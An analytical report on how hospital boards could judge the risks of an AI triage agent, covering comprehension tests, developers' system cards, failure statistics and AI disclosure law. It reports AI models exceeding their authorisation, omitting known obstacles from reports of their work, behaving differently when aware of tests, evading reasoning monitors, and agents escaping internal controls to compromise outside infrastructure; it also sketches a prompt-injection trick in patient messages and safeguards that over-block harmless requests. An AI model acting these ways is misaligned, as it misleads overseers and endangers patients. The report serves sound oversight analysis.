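Allowing retries can greatly raise the chance of passing a test that requires every answer to be right. Suppose a test has ten questions and a board member has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Her chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If she may retry each missed question once, with the same chance of success, her chance of missing a question both times is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. She then has a 96 per cent chance of passing each question and about a 66 per cent chance of passing all ten.

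| Chance of getting each question right | All ten at the first attempt | All ten with one retry per question | At least eight of ten, without retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Under 1% | 17% | 17% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 68% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 99% |

Requiring a perfect score without retries is a poor rule, because it fails four in ten of the people who know nearly everything. The other two rules are about as strict as each other. Barrett and colleagues' rule of five right answers out of six is similar to those two, and would pass a member who knows 80 per cent of the material 66 per cent of the time.

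Someone who passes with eight out of ten may have missed the two most important questions, for example how many patients the agent could harm and how to switch it off. Requiring a perfect score but allowing retries prevents this, so it is probably better for a short test on essential points.

Real answers aren't independent, because people who know one answer tend to know the others. According to Kasperbauer and colleagues, people in the national biobank survey got 83 per cent of the 21 questions right on average. If everyone had an independent 83 per cent chance of getting each question right, about 2 per cent would have had perfect scores, but 20 per cent did. The table therefore probably exaggerates how often luck decides the result.

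A board must also decide which of its members have to pass. If all nine members of a board had to pass, and each had a 66 per cent chance, the board would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time. If only one member had to pass, the board would almost certainly succeed, but the other eight could vote without understanding the risks. Requiring a majority to pass, including whoever presents the proposal, might be a reasonable compromise.

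### When investors fail

Financial regulators take a milder approach to people who fail. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, a firm that sells a complex product without giving advice must first ask the customer about her knowledge and experience. If her answers suggest the product isn't appropriate, or if she refuses to answer, the firm must warn her, but it may then let her buy the product anyway. The law sets no pass mark, so firms largely design and mark their own tests, even though they make money when customers go ahead.

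One such product, the contract for difference, lets people bet on price movements with far more money than they put down. Firms already had to ask customers about their knowledge in 2018, when the European Securities and Markets Authority reported that studies by national regulators had found that 74 to 89 per cent of retail accounts typically lost money. These losses don't show that customers misunderstood the product, since people can understand a bet and still lose it. But the authority evidently didn't think tests and warnings were protecting people enough, because it limited how much customers could borrow and made firms publish the share of accounts that lose money.

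A hospital could learn from both measures. A supplier that wrote the board's test would have the same reason to make it easy as an investment firm does. Even a board that passed might need strict limits on what the agent may do. The rule that lets customers ignore the warning is harder to apply to a hospital, because an investor who ignores it risks her own money, while a board would be putting patients at risk.

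### When deployers fail

Most of the panel's reasons for leniency assume that people who fail risk only themselves. One ethicist whom Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed said that researchers should leave volunteers alone if they would rather think about lunch at McDonald's during the explanation. But a board member who ignores the explanation puts patients at risk rather than himself.

Interviewees who relied on other safeguards were assuming that somebody else understood the risks. *A Matter of Aspiration Since 1966 (At Least)* (Wieten, Blythe and Magnus, 2019) defends the idea of consent as an aspiration and traces it to Henry Beecher, a doctor who criticised unethical experiments. Beecher thought researchers must strive for informed consent even if they can't fully obtain it, but he considered an informed and responsible investigator a more reliable safeguard. The hospital board is more like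 Beecher's investigator than his patients, so if its members don't understand the agent, perhaps nobody who can stop it does.

Teaching is also more practical for a board than for biobank volunteers. One interviewee remarked that nobody is proposing eight hours of study before a volunteer can join a biobank, and for thousands of volunteers that would be absurd. But if nine board members each studied the agent for eight hours, they would spend 72 hours in total, which is less than three seconds for each of the about 100,000 messages it handles in a year.

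A volunteer who fails also loses the chance to take part, and a strict rule would exclude the least educated people most often, because they had the most trouble with the biobank quiz. But board members who fail can study and try again, hire an adviser, or recruit a colleague who understands the system. For them, a driving test is a better comparison than a consent form. An examiner fails a learner who drives badly, even one who needs the licence for work, because he might run somebody over.

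Turning away a deployer can still harm the people it is meant to protect. In a Tanzanian trial of vaccines against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, girls aged 12 or over had to score more than 90 per cent on a test of understanding, and a parent or guardian had to do so for younger girls. *A dose-reduction HPV vaccine immunobridging trial of two HPV vaccines* says that anyone who failed could retake the test twice. If a father failed all three times, his daughter could not get the vaccine through the trial. The researchers also set the same pass mark for a parent deciding for a child as for a twelve-year-old, which doesn't fit the view that deciding for others takes more understanding.

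Patients could lose out in the same way if the agent is safer than the present queue. If it would prevent one death a year, putting off the decision for six months because the board failed its test would result in half an additional death on average. Nobody knows in advance whether the agent is that good, and a board that fails the test is badly placed to judge. But the possible harm from delay is a reason to respond to failure with something more useful than a flat refusal. The hospital could run the agent on old messages, or let it rank new ones while a nurse still reads them all on the day they arrive, and test the board again a month later.

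Beskow and Weinfurt advise researchers to find out how many people would pass before fixing a pass mark. This makes sense for volunteers, because it exposes questions that are needlessly hard. It would be risky for a board that sets its own mark, since members who had seen their scores would be even more tempted to back down than the panel was. The hospital could try the questions on another hospital's board and have people outside its own board, perhaps a group of patients, set the mark before any member takes the test. Somebody would also have to write the correct answers, and for many questions about the model only the developer could supply them.

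## What frontier developers tell deployers, and what deployers make of it

A board that wanted to know how often a model hides its mistakes, or how easily a stranger can trick it, would have to look in the developer's system card. These cards include much that is unflattering to the developer, but they mostly cover dangers that worry governments more than hospitals. The board would have to work out for itself what the cards mean for a patient's message.

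### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

Anthropic offers Fable for general use, with safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help a researcher or an attacker. These safeguards also block some harmless requests. For example, a laboratory worker might write to the hospital that she has pricked herself while handling dangerous bacteria. If a safeguard stopped the agent from processing this, someone would have to make sure her message stayed on the list.

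Going by its contents page, OpenAI's card has about three pages on health and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and about fifty on alignment and monitorability, which gives a fair idea of its priorities. Alignment here means whether the model does what its users and developer intend, and monitorability means how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, for instance from the model's written reasoning. The health pages cover HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions, and mental-health conversations with simulated users. Neither tests the model on sorting an inbox. OpenAI also corrected some of the health figures on 22 September, so a hospital that filed the card on its release day would have the wrong ones.

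The hospital might learn more from the two pages on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Anyone with a portal account can send text to the agent, and a patient who discovered that "rank this message first" works would probably tell others.

| What the hospital wants to know | What the developers publish | What the hospital must still find out |
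|---|---|---|
| How often the model fails | Test results on subjects such as health, coding and security, some of them compared with an earlier model | How often the agent ranks an urgent message too low |
| Who may use it | Anthropic offers Fable for general use | Whether sorting patients' messages is a sensible use |
| What safeguards it has | Anthropic blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity; OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools | Whether a safeguard could hold up a patient's message |
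| What the tests may have missed | OpenAI warns that awareness of being tested limits its alignment results | What the agent does with kinds of message that nobody tried |

Developers leave some things out on purpose. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the models Anthropic released in June, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. A board doesn't need to know the number of parameters. It might want to know whether the training data included many messages from people who write broken English, though it would learn more by testing the agent on such messages.

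The cards are also long, and they go out of date quickly. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary for people who already know something about system cards, Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long. At two minutes a page, each board member would need nearly seven hours to read it. The commentary also describes a separate risk report from August as highly relevant. It advises confused readers to ask an AI model such as Fable, which is practical but means relying on a product to explain its own faults.

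Both models had successors within eleven weeks. Anthropic had released the previous version in June, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives 9 November as the release date of the next one. A board that reconsidered its approval with every version would have had three cards to read in five months. The November card appears to describe some risks by what has changed, judging by a section called "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta" in Mowshowitz's guide *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). This saves time for people who read every card, but a newcomer would need the earlier assessment too.

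Developers sometimes correct the cards as well. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the June models two days after publishing it, fixing several charts labeled with the wrong model's name and a mistake in the description of one result. Prompt corrections are a good sign in a developer, but they help only deployers who check the card again.

### What the failure figures mean for a buyer

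OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorisation. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the finished product's safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. OpenAI told customers that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

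This is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't mean that the model never fails. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. Its chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A model that passes 300 trials out of 300 could therefore fail about once in a hundred. The hospital receives about 100,000 messages a year, so that rate would mean 1,000 failures a year if every message gave the agent an opportunity to fail in this way. Most messages don't, so the true number would be much lower, but the hospital can't work out from the test how much lower.

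Another problem is that a comparison with an earlier model doesn't show how often either model fails. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own coding work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Halving a failure rate could mean reducing it from two in 100 messages to one in 100, or from two in 100,000 to one in 100,000. A hospital with 100,000 messages a year could expect 1,000 failures in the first case and one in the second. The simulation was large, but it used programming tasks, so even the exact rate might not carry over to an inbox.

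Developers state some of their most important findings in words rather than numbers. In the September card, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "low", after earlier calling it "very low". A board can tell that the risk has gone up, but not by how much, or whether "low" is low enough for an agent that can open every patient's record.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also reports problems with two new models. According to the company's list of highlights, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, got worse during development, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

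The finding about obstacles could affect patients directly. Suppose a login fault prevents the agent from opening thirty patients' records. The agent ranks their messages without the records and reports that the inbox is sorted. A nurse who knew about the fault would look at those thirty messages herself, but nobody has told her. OpenAI has been honest about this weakness, and on Millum and Bromwich's account it has probably done most of what it owes the board. But the card describes the weakness in a section called "Blocker Deception", which a board member looking for anything about patients would probably skip.

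### What developers' safety frameworks promise

A system card describes particular models, while a safety framework is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its AI systems in general. A deployer might reasonably look at the framework when deciding how far to trust the card. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

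| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if one company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Oversight within the company | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified. All of them scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and several used words such as "severe" without defining them. Many wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, so customers can't predict what the companies would do.

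These scores are harsh, partly because of the researchers' method. The criteria follow a proposal that one of the researchers helped write. The scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also date from 2025, and some frameworks may have improved since. But a company that adopted all its competitors' best commitments would score 54 per cent, so an impossible standard isn't the only reason for the low scores.

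These frameworks concern catastrophes such as biological weapons, so the hospital would learn very little about its inbox from even a perfect one. A perfect framework would be more useful for judging whether to defer to the developer. A board member might write in her Personal Understanding Statement that she trusts the developer's results because people outside the project team check them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and at least half scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk. For most of these companies, she would need other evidence to support her statement.

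### Why an honest developer knows only part of the risk

Even if a developer tested its model thoroughly and published everything it found, it couldn't tell the board how many patients the agent would harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on the context, its instructions, the tools it can use and the other systems it works with. The developer controls few of these at the hospital.

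The harm also depends on what people do with the model's output, which no test of the model could detect. Two hospitals could use the same agent, and it could rank a woman with a blood clot near the bottom of the list at both. If a nurse at one hospital reads the bottom of the list every evening, the woman gets a call that night, but at the other, where nobody does this, she waits three days.

People adapt to the agent as well. If patients learned that messages mentioning chest pain get a quick answer, some would mention it in every message, and the ranking would become less useful for everyone. The hospital could foresee this more easily than the developer, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

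Rare failures are hard to find in any setting. In the invented figures for the hospital, one message in every 200,000 led to a death or lasting injury. If the hospital tried the agent on 5,000 old messages, the test would have about a one in 40 chance of including such a case. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, the hospital would need about 600,000 messages, nearly six years' worth. Even OpenAI's test of 54,000 simulated tasks, which is very large by most standards, would have only about a one in four chance of including a failure that happens once in 200,000 tasks.

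The hospital can partly solve this problem by counting a more common event that leads to the harm. Ten weeks of old messages would include about 400 urgent ones, and if the agent ranked 20 of them too low, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 8 per cent. Doctors could then estimate how often such a delay does lasting damage. This only works for failures that somebody has thought of, so it wouldn't reveal, for instance, that the agent occasionally copies one patient's details into another's record.

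A third, newer difficulty is that models increasingly show signs of noticing when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. OpenAI named evaluation awareness as a limit on its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course. He also thinks tests become more misleading over time, so a new model with the same score as the old one may be worse.

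That goes further than the finding, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The hospital should probably worry about this more for some tests than others. If the agent ranks "indigestion" too low because it doesn't know how local farmers talk, it will most likely make the same mistake whether or not it recognises a test. Recognising a test could more easily change whether it stays out of records it has no reason to open. The agent might also recognise a test that uses last year's messages, so the results would be more convincing if it ranked new messages while nurses still read them all.

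Developers try to compensate by monitoring models at work, including the reasoning the models write down before acting. This is getting harder. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for outside customers, although this takes considerable computing power. That would presumably cover an agent that opens patients' records. But a monitor that checks for a model acting against instructions would not detect one that follows its instructions and puts a blood clot 140th.

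Specialists can also draw different conclusions from the same results. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that several of OpenAI's claims in the September card lack justification, including the claim that the model can't hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also suggests that some of the model's better behaviour in tests may be a warning sign. A board member can't settle this dispute by reading the card more carefully. She could give more weight to outside testers, and OpenAI included alignment evaluations by a British government institute and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception.

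The hospital's own records have gaps too. In an experiment in *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a log of 7,200 runs of an AI agent was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two stricter safety rules, because the rules would have made the agent try again after a refusal and the log contained no refusals. So even after running the agent for a year, a hospital that wanted to tighten its rules might have to run new tests to learn what effect the changes would have.

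### How people read AI documentation

Researchers have studied what developers write in their documents more than what readers learn from them. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) summarises several earlier studies of model cards, the short descriptions of AI models from which system cards developed. One found that developers who share models on the website Hugging Face tended to fill in the training details on their cards and neglect evaluations and environmental effects. A review of more than 300 tools for auditing AI found that identifying and communicating harms had received far less attention than measuring technical performance.

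Readers without technical training have trouble with these documents. A study of regulators and civil society organisations found that the technical details often didn't match the decisions these readers had to make, and that the documents didn't explain the real-world consequences of the risks clearly enough. The hospital board would probably have the same complaint about a card that covers cybersecurity at length but doesn't mention triage.

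Shorter documents may help. Non-experts who were shown long and short model cards found the long ones harder to understand, but the short ones made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A company selling a model therefore has a small reason to prefer the long version. These were readers' own ratings, though, and people in the consent studies were poor judges of what they had understood.

Another group of researchers measured comprehension instead. They redesigned the confusion matrix, a table that counts a system's right and wrong answers of each kind, and found that explaining the terms in context and showing the direction in which to read the data helped non-experts understand it. This is what the table might look like for the hospital in a typical week, if the agent also wrongly marked one in ten of the other messages as urgent:

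| | Agent marks it urgent | Agent marks it not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Message is urgent | 38 | 2 |
| Message is not urgent | 196 | 1,764 |

The top row gives the supplier's figure of 95 per cent. But only 38 of the 234 messages the agent marks as urgent, or about one in six, really are. Nurses who open five false alarms for every real emergency may start to take the agent's warnings less seriously. The calculation needs only the table's four numbers, but a board member who had never seen such a table might not know to do it.

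Bogucka and colleagues also held focus groups with 12 people, then designed a short card that describes one use of an AI system, including its benefits, its risks and the measures taken against those risks. To test it, they had 235 people read either the card or a full impact assessment report and write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. The participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public chosen to resemble the US population. In all three groups, people with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. They also strongly preferred the card, especially the members of the public.

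The task is realistic, since compliance experts do write to ethics committees to recommend or oppose AI systems. It's also more demanding than a memory test, because people had to use the information to argue for a decision. But the quality of an email measures understanding only indirectly. Somebody could write a good one by copying the main points from a clear card without being able to say what would change if the system were used elsewhere. The researchers were also testing their own design, and they compared it with a report on a particular use rather than a 200-page system card.

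None of these studies tested whether the people who approve a frontier model, such as hospital boards, company directors or public officials, understood its risks after reading the system card. Medical researchers have measured this kind of understanding among trial participants. The trial of the impact card suggests that a clearer document would help approvers, but it doesn't show how much they understand now.

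### Whom 272 experts hold responsible

If deployers can't learn enough from the documents, somebody else may have to take more responsibility. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

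The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, and agreed most clearly on this for malicious use and failures of the AI system itself. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks. Affected people received only 2 or 3 for most, although the experts considered both them and users highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk", which fairly describes the woman with the sore calf.

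Deployers came in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. For the most severe ones, such as weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers would act too late or on too small a scale. That argument is convincing for a biological weapon but much less so for a misranked message, because the hospital decides whether a nurse checks the list. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination, and overreliance on AI or unsafe use of it, and a hospital can do something about all three.

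The experts agreed more about who bears primary responsibility than about who bears a moderate amount, so the study gives deployers less guidance than it gives developers. It also counted a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal role in the harm all as responsibility. A hospital might have a strong duty to protect its patients from a flaw in the model but very little ability to fix it, and a single score would hide the difference.

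The panel may also have been unusually worried about AI, since its members specialise in AI risks and some had nominated themselves. Four-fifths came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. Banks deploy AI systems, so they might welcome the conclusion that developers bear most of the responsibility.

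Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility for a risk, it can end up being no one's responsibility. This could happen at the hospital even if everyone were diligent and honest. The developer might leave testing with broken English to the hospitals, because they know their own patients, while the hospital assumes that a company with a 200-page system card must have done that testing already.

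## What the law now requires developers to disclose and deployers to know

The law could specify who must tell whom what, so that the developer and the hospital don't each assume the other has done the testing. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to do this. Most of their rules require developers to publish information. Some require suppliers to inform the organisations that buy their products, and a few cover what the buyer must know. Rules that come closer to requiring understanding tend to be weaker or take effect later, much as medical consent law regulates what doctors say more than what patients understand.

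### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. According to Merken and Scarcella's Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), any AI company whose revenue exceeds $500 million must explain publicly how it judges certain dangers, such as people losing control of its technology or using it to develop a biological weapon. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

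The act is about catastrophes, which it defines roughly as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If the hospital's agent caused one death every two years, those deaths would fall outside the definition because they would be separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California lets companies design their own ways of managing risk because they have much of the technical expertise. The law makes them disclose their evidence and gives government bodies the power to check it. One aim is to gather evidence for future laws. The law could achieve that even if no hospital board read what the companies published.

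New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois act as closely modelled on the California and New York laws. Illinois also requires a public transparency report for each new frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act's main addition is an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent third party to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states.

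An outside audit could help a board member justify deferring to a developer, especially one that has no internal audit. But the auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the act, and a developer could obey it even if its model misread every message about indigestion.

There is no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella found no broad duty on developers to tell the public about dangerous or deceptive model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Anthropic has reported that some Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Another company that found something similar in testing might have no clear obligation to disclose it.

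Older federal laws apply in particular circumstances. A public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That is a poor test for a hospital, because a weakness that delays care for hundreds of patients may not affect the share price. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is, for example by concealing a known security weakness. A developer that hides a problem is therefore at greater risk of action by the commission than one that never looks for it, a gap that Millum and Bromwich's account also leaves.

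### What European suppliers must tell a hospital

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to informing the board. Under the Act, a "provider" is any company that builds an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market. The hospital's agent could have two providers: the developer that trained the model and a supplier that built the agent from it.

Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 13*, the supplier of a high-risk system must provide instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can comprehend. The instructions must include:

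- how accurate the system is, how the supplier measured this, and what could change it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- how well it performs for particular groups of people, "when appropriate";
- how people can oversee it.

This would be a great improvement on a two-hundred-page system card. A board could use the item on groups to ask how the agent handles messages from older farmers or people who write broken English. Article 13 covers foreseeable dangers as well as known ones, so it is closer to Dougherty's duty than to Millum and Bromwich's rule. A supplier couldn't excuse itself by saying it hadn't thought about people with poor English if a sensible supplier would have.

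But none of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay.

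Systems already on the market by then can remain exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. If the hospital bought its agent now and the supplier replaced the underlying model every few months, a regulator might consider that a significant design change, and the supplier might well disagree.

It is also unclear whether the agent would count as high-risk. The act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, classes software that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if the software makes no clinical assessment. It does the same with software that allocates scarce home care hours, since this affects who gets help. Software that only works out which official should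 handle a benefits application is not high-risk. The hospital could argue that its portal isn't an emergency service and that patients with emergencies should phone for an ambulance, but the woman with the sore calf doesn't know she has an emergency.

If the agent assesses symptoms, it might instead be a medical device. That could make it high-risk, but the hospital would wait eight months longer for the instructions. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in Article 13, where the law covering the product already gives equal protection.

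### What the model's developer must pass on

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has separately required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that want to build those models into their own systems enough information for "a good understanding" of what the models can and can't do. A hospital that built its own agent would be entitled to this information, but one that bought a finished agent would depend on what the supplier chose to pass on until Article 13 took effect.

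*Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. They include the model's architecture, number of parameters, maximum input size and licence, but not its failure rates or test results, which is an odd selection from a hospital's point of view. The developer must keep its test results in a separate file and give them to regulators who ask. A supplier could argue that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how often it fails, but a developer that wanted to disclose little could point to the list.

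Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The code requires a developer to answer a supplier's request for information within 14 days, according to the law firm Kennedys. The developer must also publish contact details for such requests and keep the documentation for each model version for ten years, according to Latham & Watkins. These steps are useful because a supplier that discovers a strange failure in an old version can at least find out whom to ask.

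The Omnibus added a more promising duty. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the legal role of provider. The original provider must then tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing, and regulators will be able to fine a provider that refuses. However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which could take just one sentence in its terms of use. A supplier that ignored this ban could then sell an agent to hospitals without having been told about the agent's known failures.

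Where a supplier builds a high-risk system around another company's model, the two must also agree in writing on what information the supplier needs. This may prove to be the most important rule for the hospital, because the supplier's instructions can't cover failures the supplier doesn't know about. How much the supplier learns will probably depend on its bargaining power, and a small company that sells software to hospitals has little when negotiating with a frontier developer.

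### Colorado and the federal rule on clinical software

In 2024 Colorado passed an act that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, and deployers to assess the effects of their systems every year. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May 2026, before the act took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping. Developers must still give deployers technical documentation, according to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions.

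According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. A place in a queue might not count as such a decision, but if it did, the hospital would have duties to patients as well. Mondaq reports that a deployer must tell a person about an adverse decision, explain how she can find out what data the tool used, and offer human review. These steps could help someone whose insurance claim a computer has turned down, but they would come too late for a woman who died while her message was 140th in the queue. Her family might still want the explanation.

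Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general must write disclosure rules by the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in court. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that xAI would have 28 days after the rules were completed to request an injunction, and that a stay barred Colorado from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court ruled on that request. So the law could be in effect for weeks or months before anyone enforces it. After that, a violation could cost up to $20,000, and only the attorney general could bring a case.

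American hospitals may also get information about predictive tools through a federal rule on health-record software. Since January 2025, the rule has required companies that sell certified software with such tools to let users see 31 facts about each one, such as its intended use, the data behind it and how well it did in tests. The rule applies to tools that the software company itself supplies, so an agent from another company could fall outside it. In December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a board should check that they still apply before relying on them.

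### What the hospital itself must know

Until July 2026, *Article 4* of the AI Act required deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of the harm it can cause, according to *AI literacy* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This came fairly close to requiring deployers to understand what they were doing, although nobody had said what level was sufficient.

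The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and added that deployers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason was that the old duty burdened companies, especially small ones. A hospital could now comply by offering a sensible course, even if half the staff misunderstood it. The duty also covers only staff and others who deal with the operation and use of AI on the hospital's behalf, so it may not cover a board member who votes for the agent but never uses it.

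The act sets stricter requirements for the people who oversee a high-risk system. Under Article 14, the supplier must provide the system in a way that enables them "to properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when they are trusting it too much, overrule it, and stop it. Article 26 then requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, who would probably be nurses. The board could approve the agent without understanding it, but the nurses would have to understand it well enough to catch its mistakes, despite having no vote on its approval.

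This division of labour is defensible, because a nurse who reads the bottom of the list every evening may save more lives than a well-informed board. But the board decides whether she has time to read it, and her competence won't help much if the board adds the task to a full day's work.

Article 26 contains other duties that would force the hospital to learn something:

- It must monitor the agent and, if it has reason to think that the agent may be endangering people, stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities.
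- It must tell affected workers and their representatives before it introduces the agent, which would give the medical assistants a chance to mention how farmers describe chest pain.
- It must tell patients that it is using the agent, if the agent falls under one of the uses in Annex III.

The hospital can stop using a dangerous agent only if it notices the danger, and patients may seldom complain about the commonest harms.

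*Article 27* comes closest to making a deployer consider the people it puts at risk. Before first using a high-risk system from Annex III, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess its effect on fundamental rights. *Recital 96* mentions health care as one such service. The hospital would have to write down who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they might suffer, who will oversee the agent, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. It would then send the results to a regulator.

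A board that did this assessment properly would have to consider the woman with the bladder infection, whose three days of pain did the hospital no harm. That would be a good start on applying the interests test to patients. But a hospital may rely on an existing assessment by the provider, and the EU's AI Office must develop a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to simplify the work. The Omnibus also lets hospitals reuse parts of their data protection assessments. These measures save time, but they make it easier for a hospital to file an assessment that nobody on the board has thought about. Article 27 doesn't apply if the agent is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

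American federal agencies have to find out more about the AI they use than private hospitals do. A White House memorandum of April 2025 required them to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects in writing and record who accepts the risk. Another, from December 2025, required agencies that buy language models to obtain at least the usage policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. A veterans' hospital would probably have to follow these instructions because the federal government runs it, but a private hospital could buy the same agent without doing so.

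### What would reach the board

The table assumes that each rule applies to the hospital and that a supplier sells it an agent built on someone else's model.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the board would get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published accounts of how the developer assesses catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same as from California |
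| Illinois's frontier law | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus an outside check on the developer's compliance |
| EU Article 53 and Code of Practice | In force | Nothing directly; the supplier gets information about the model |
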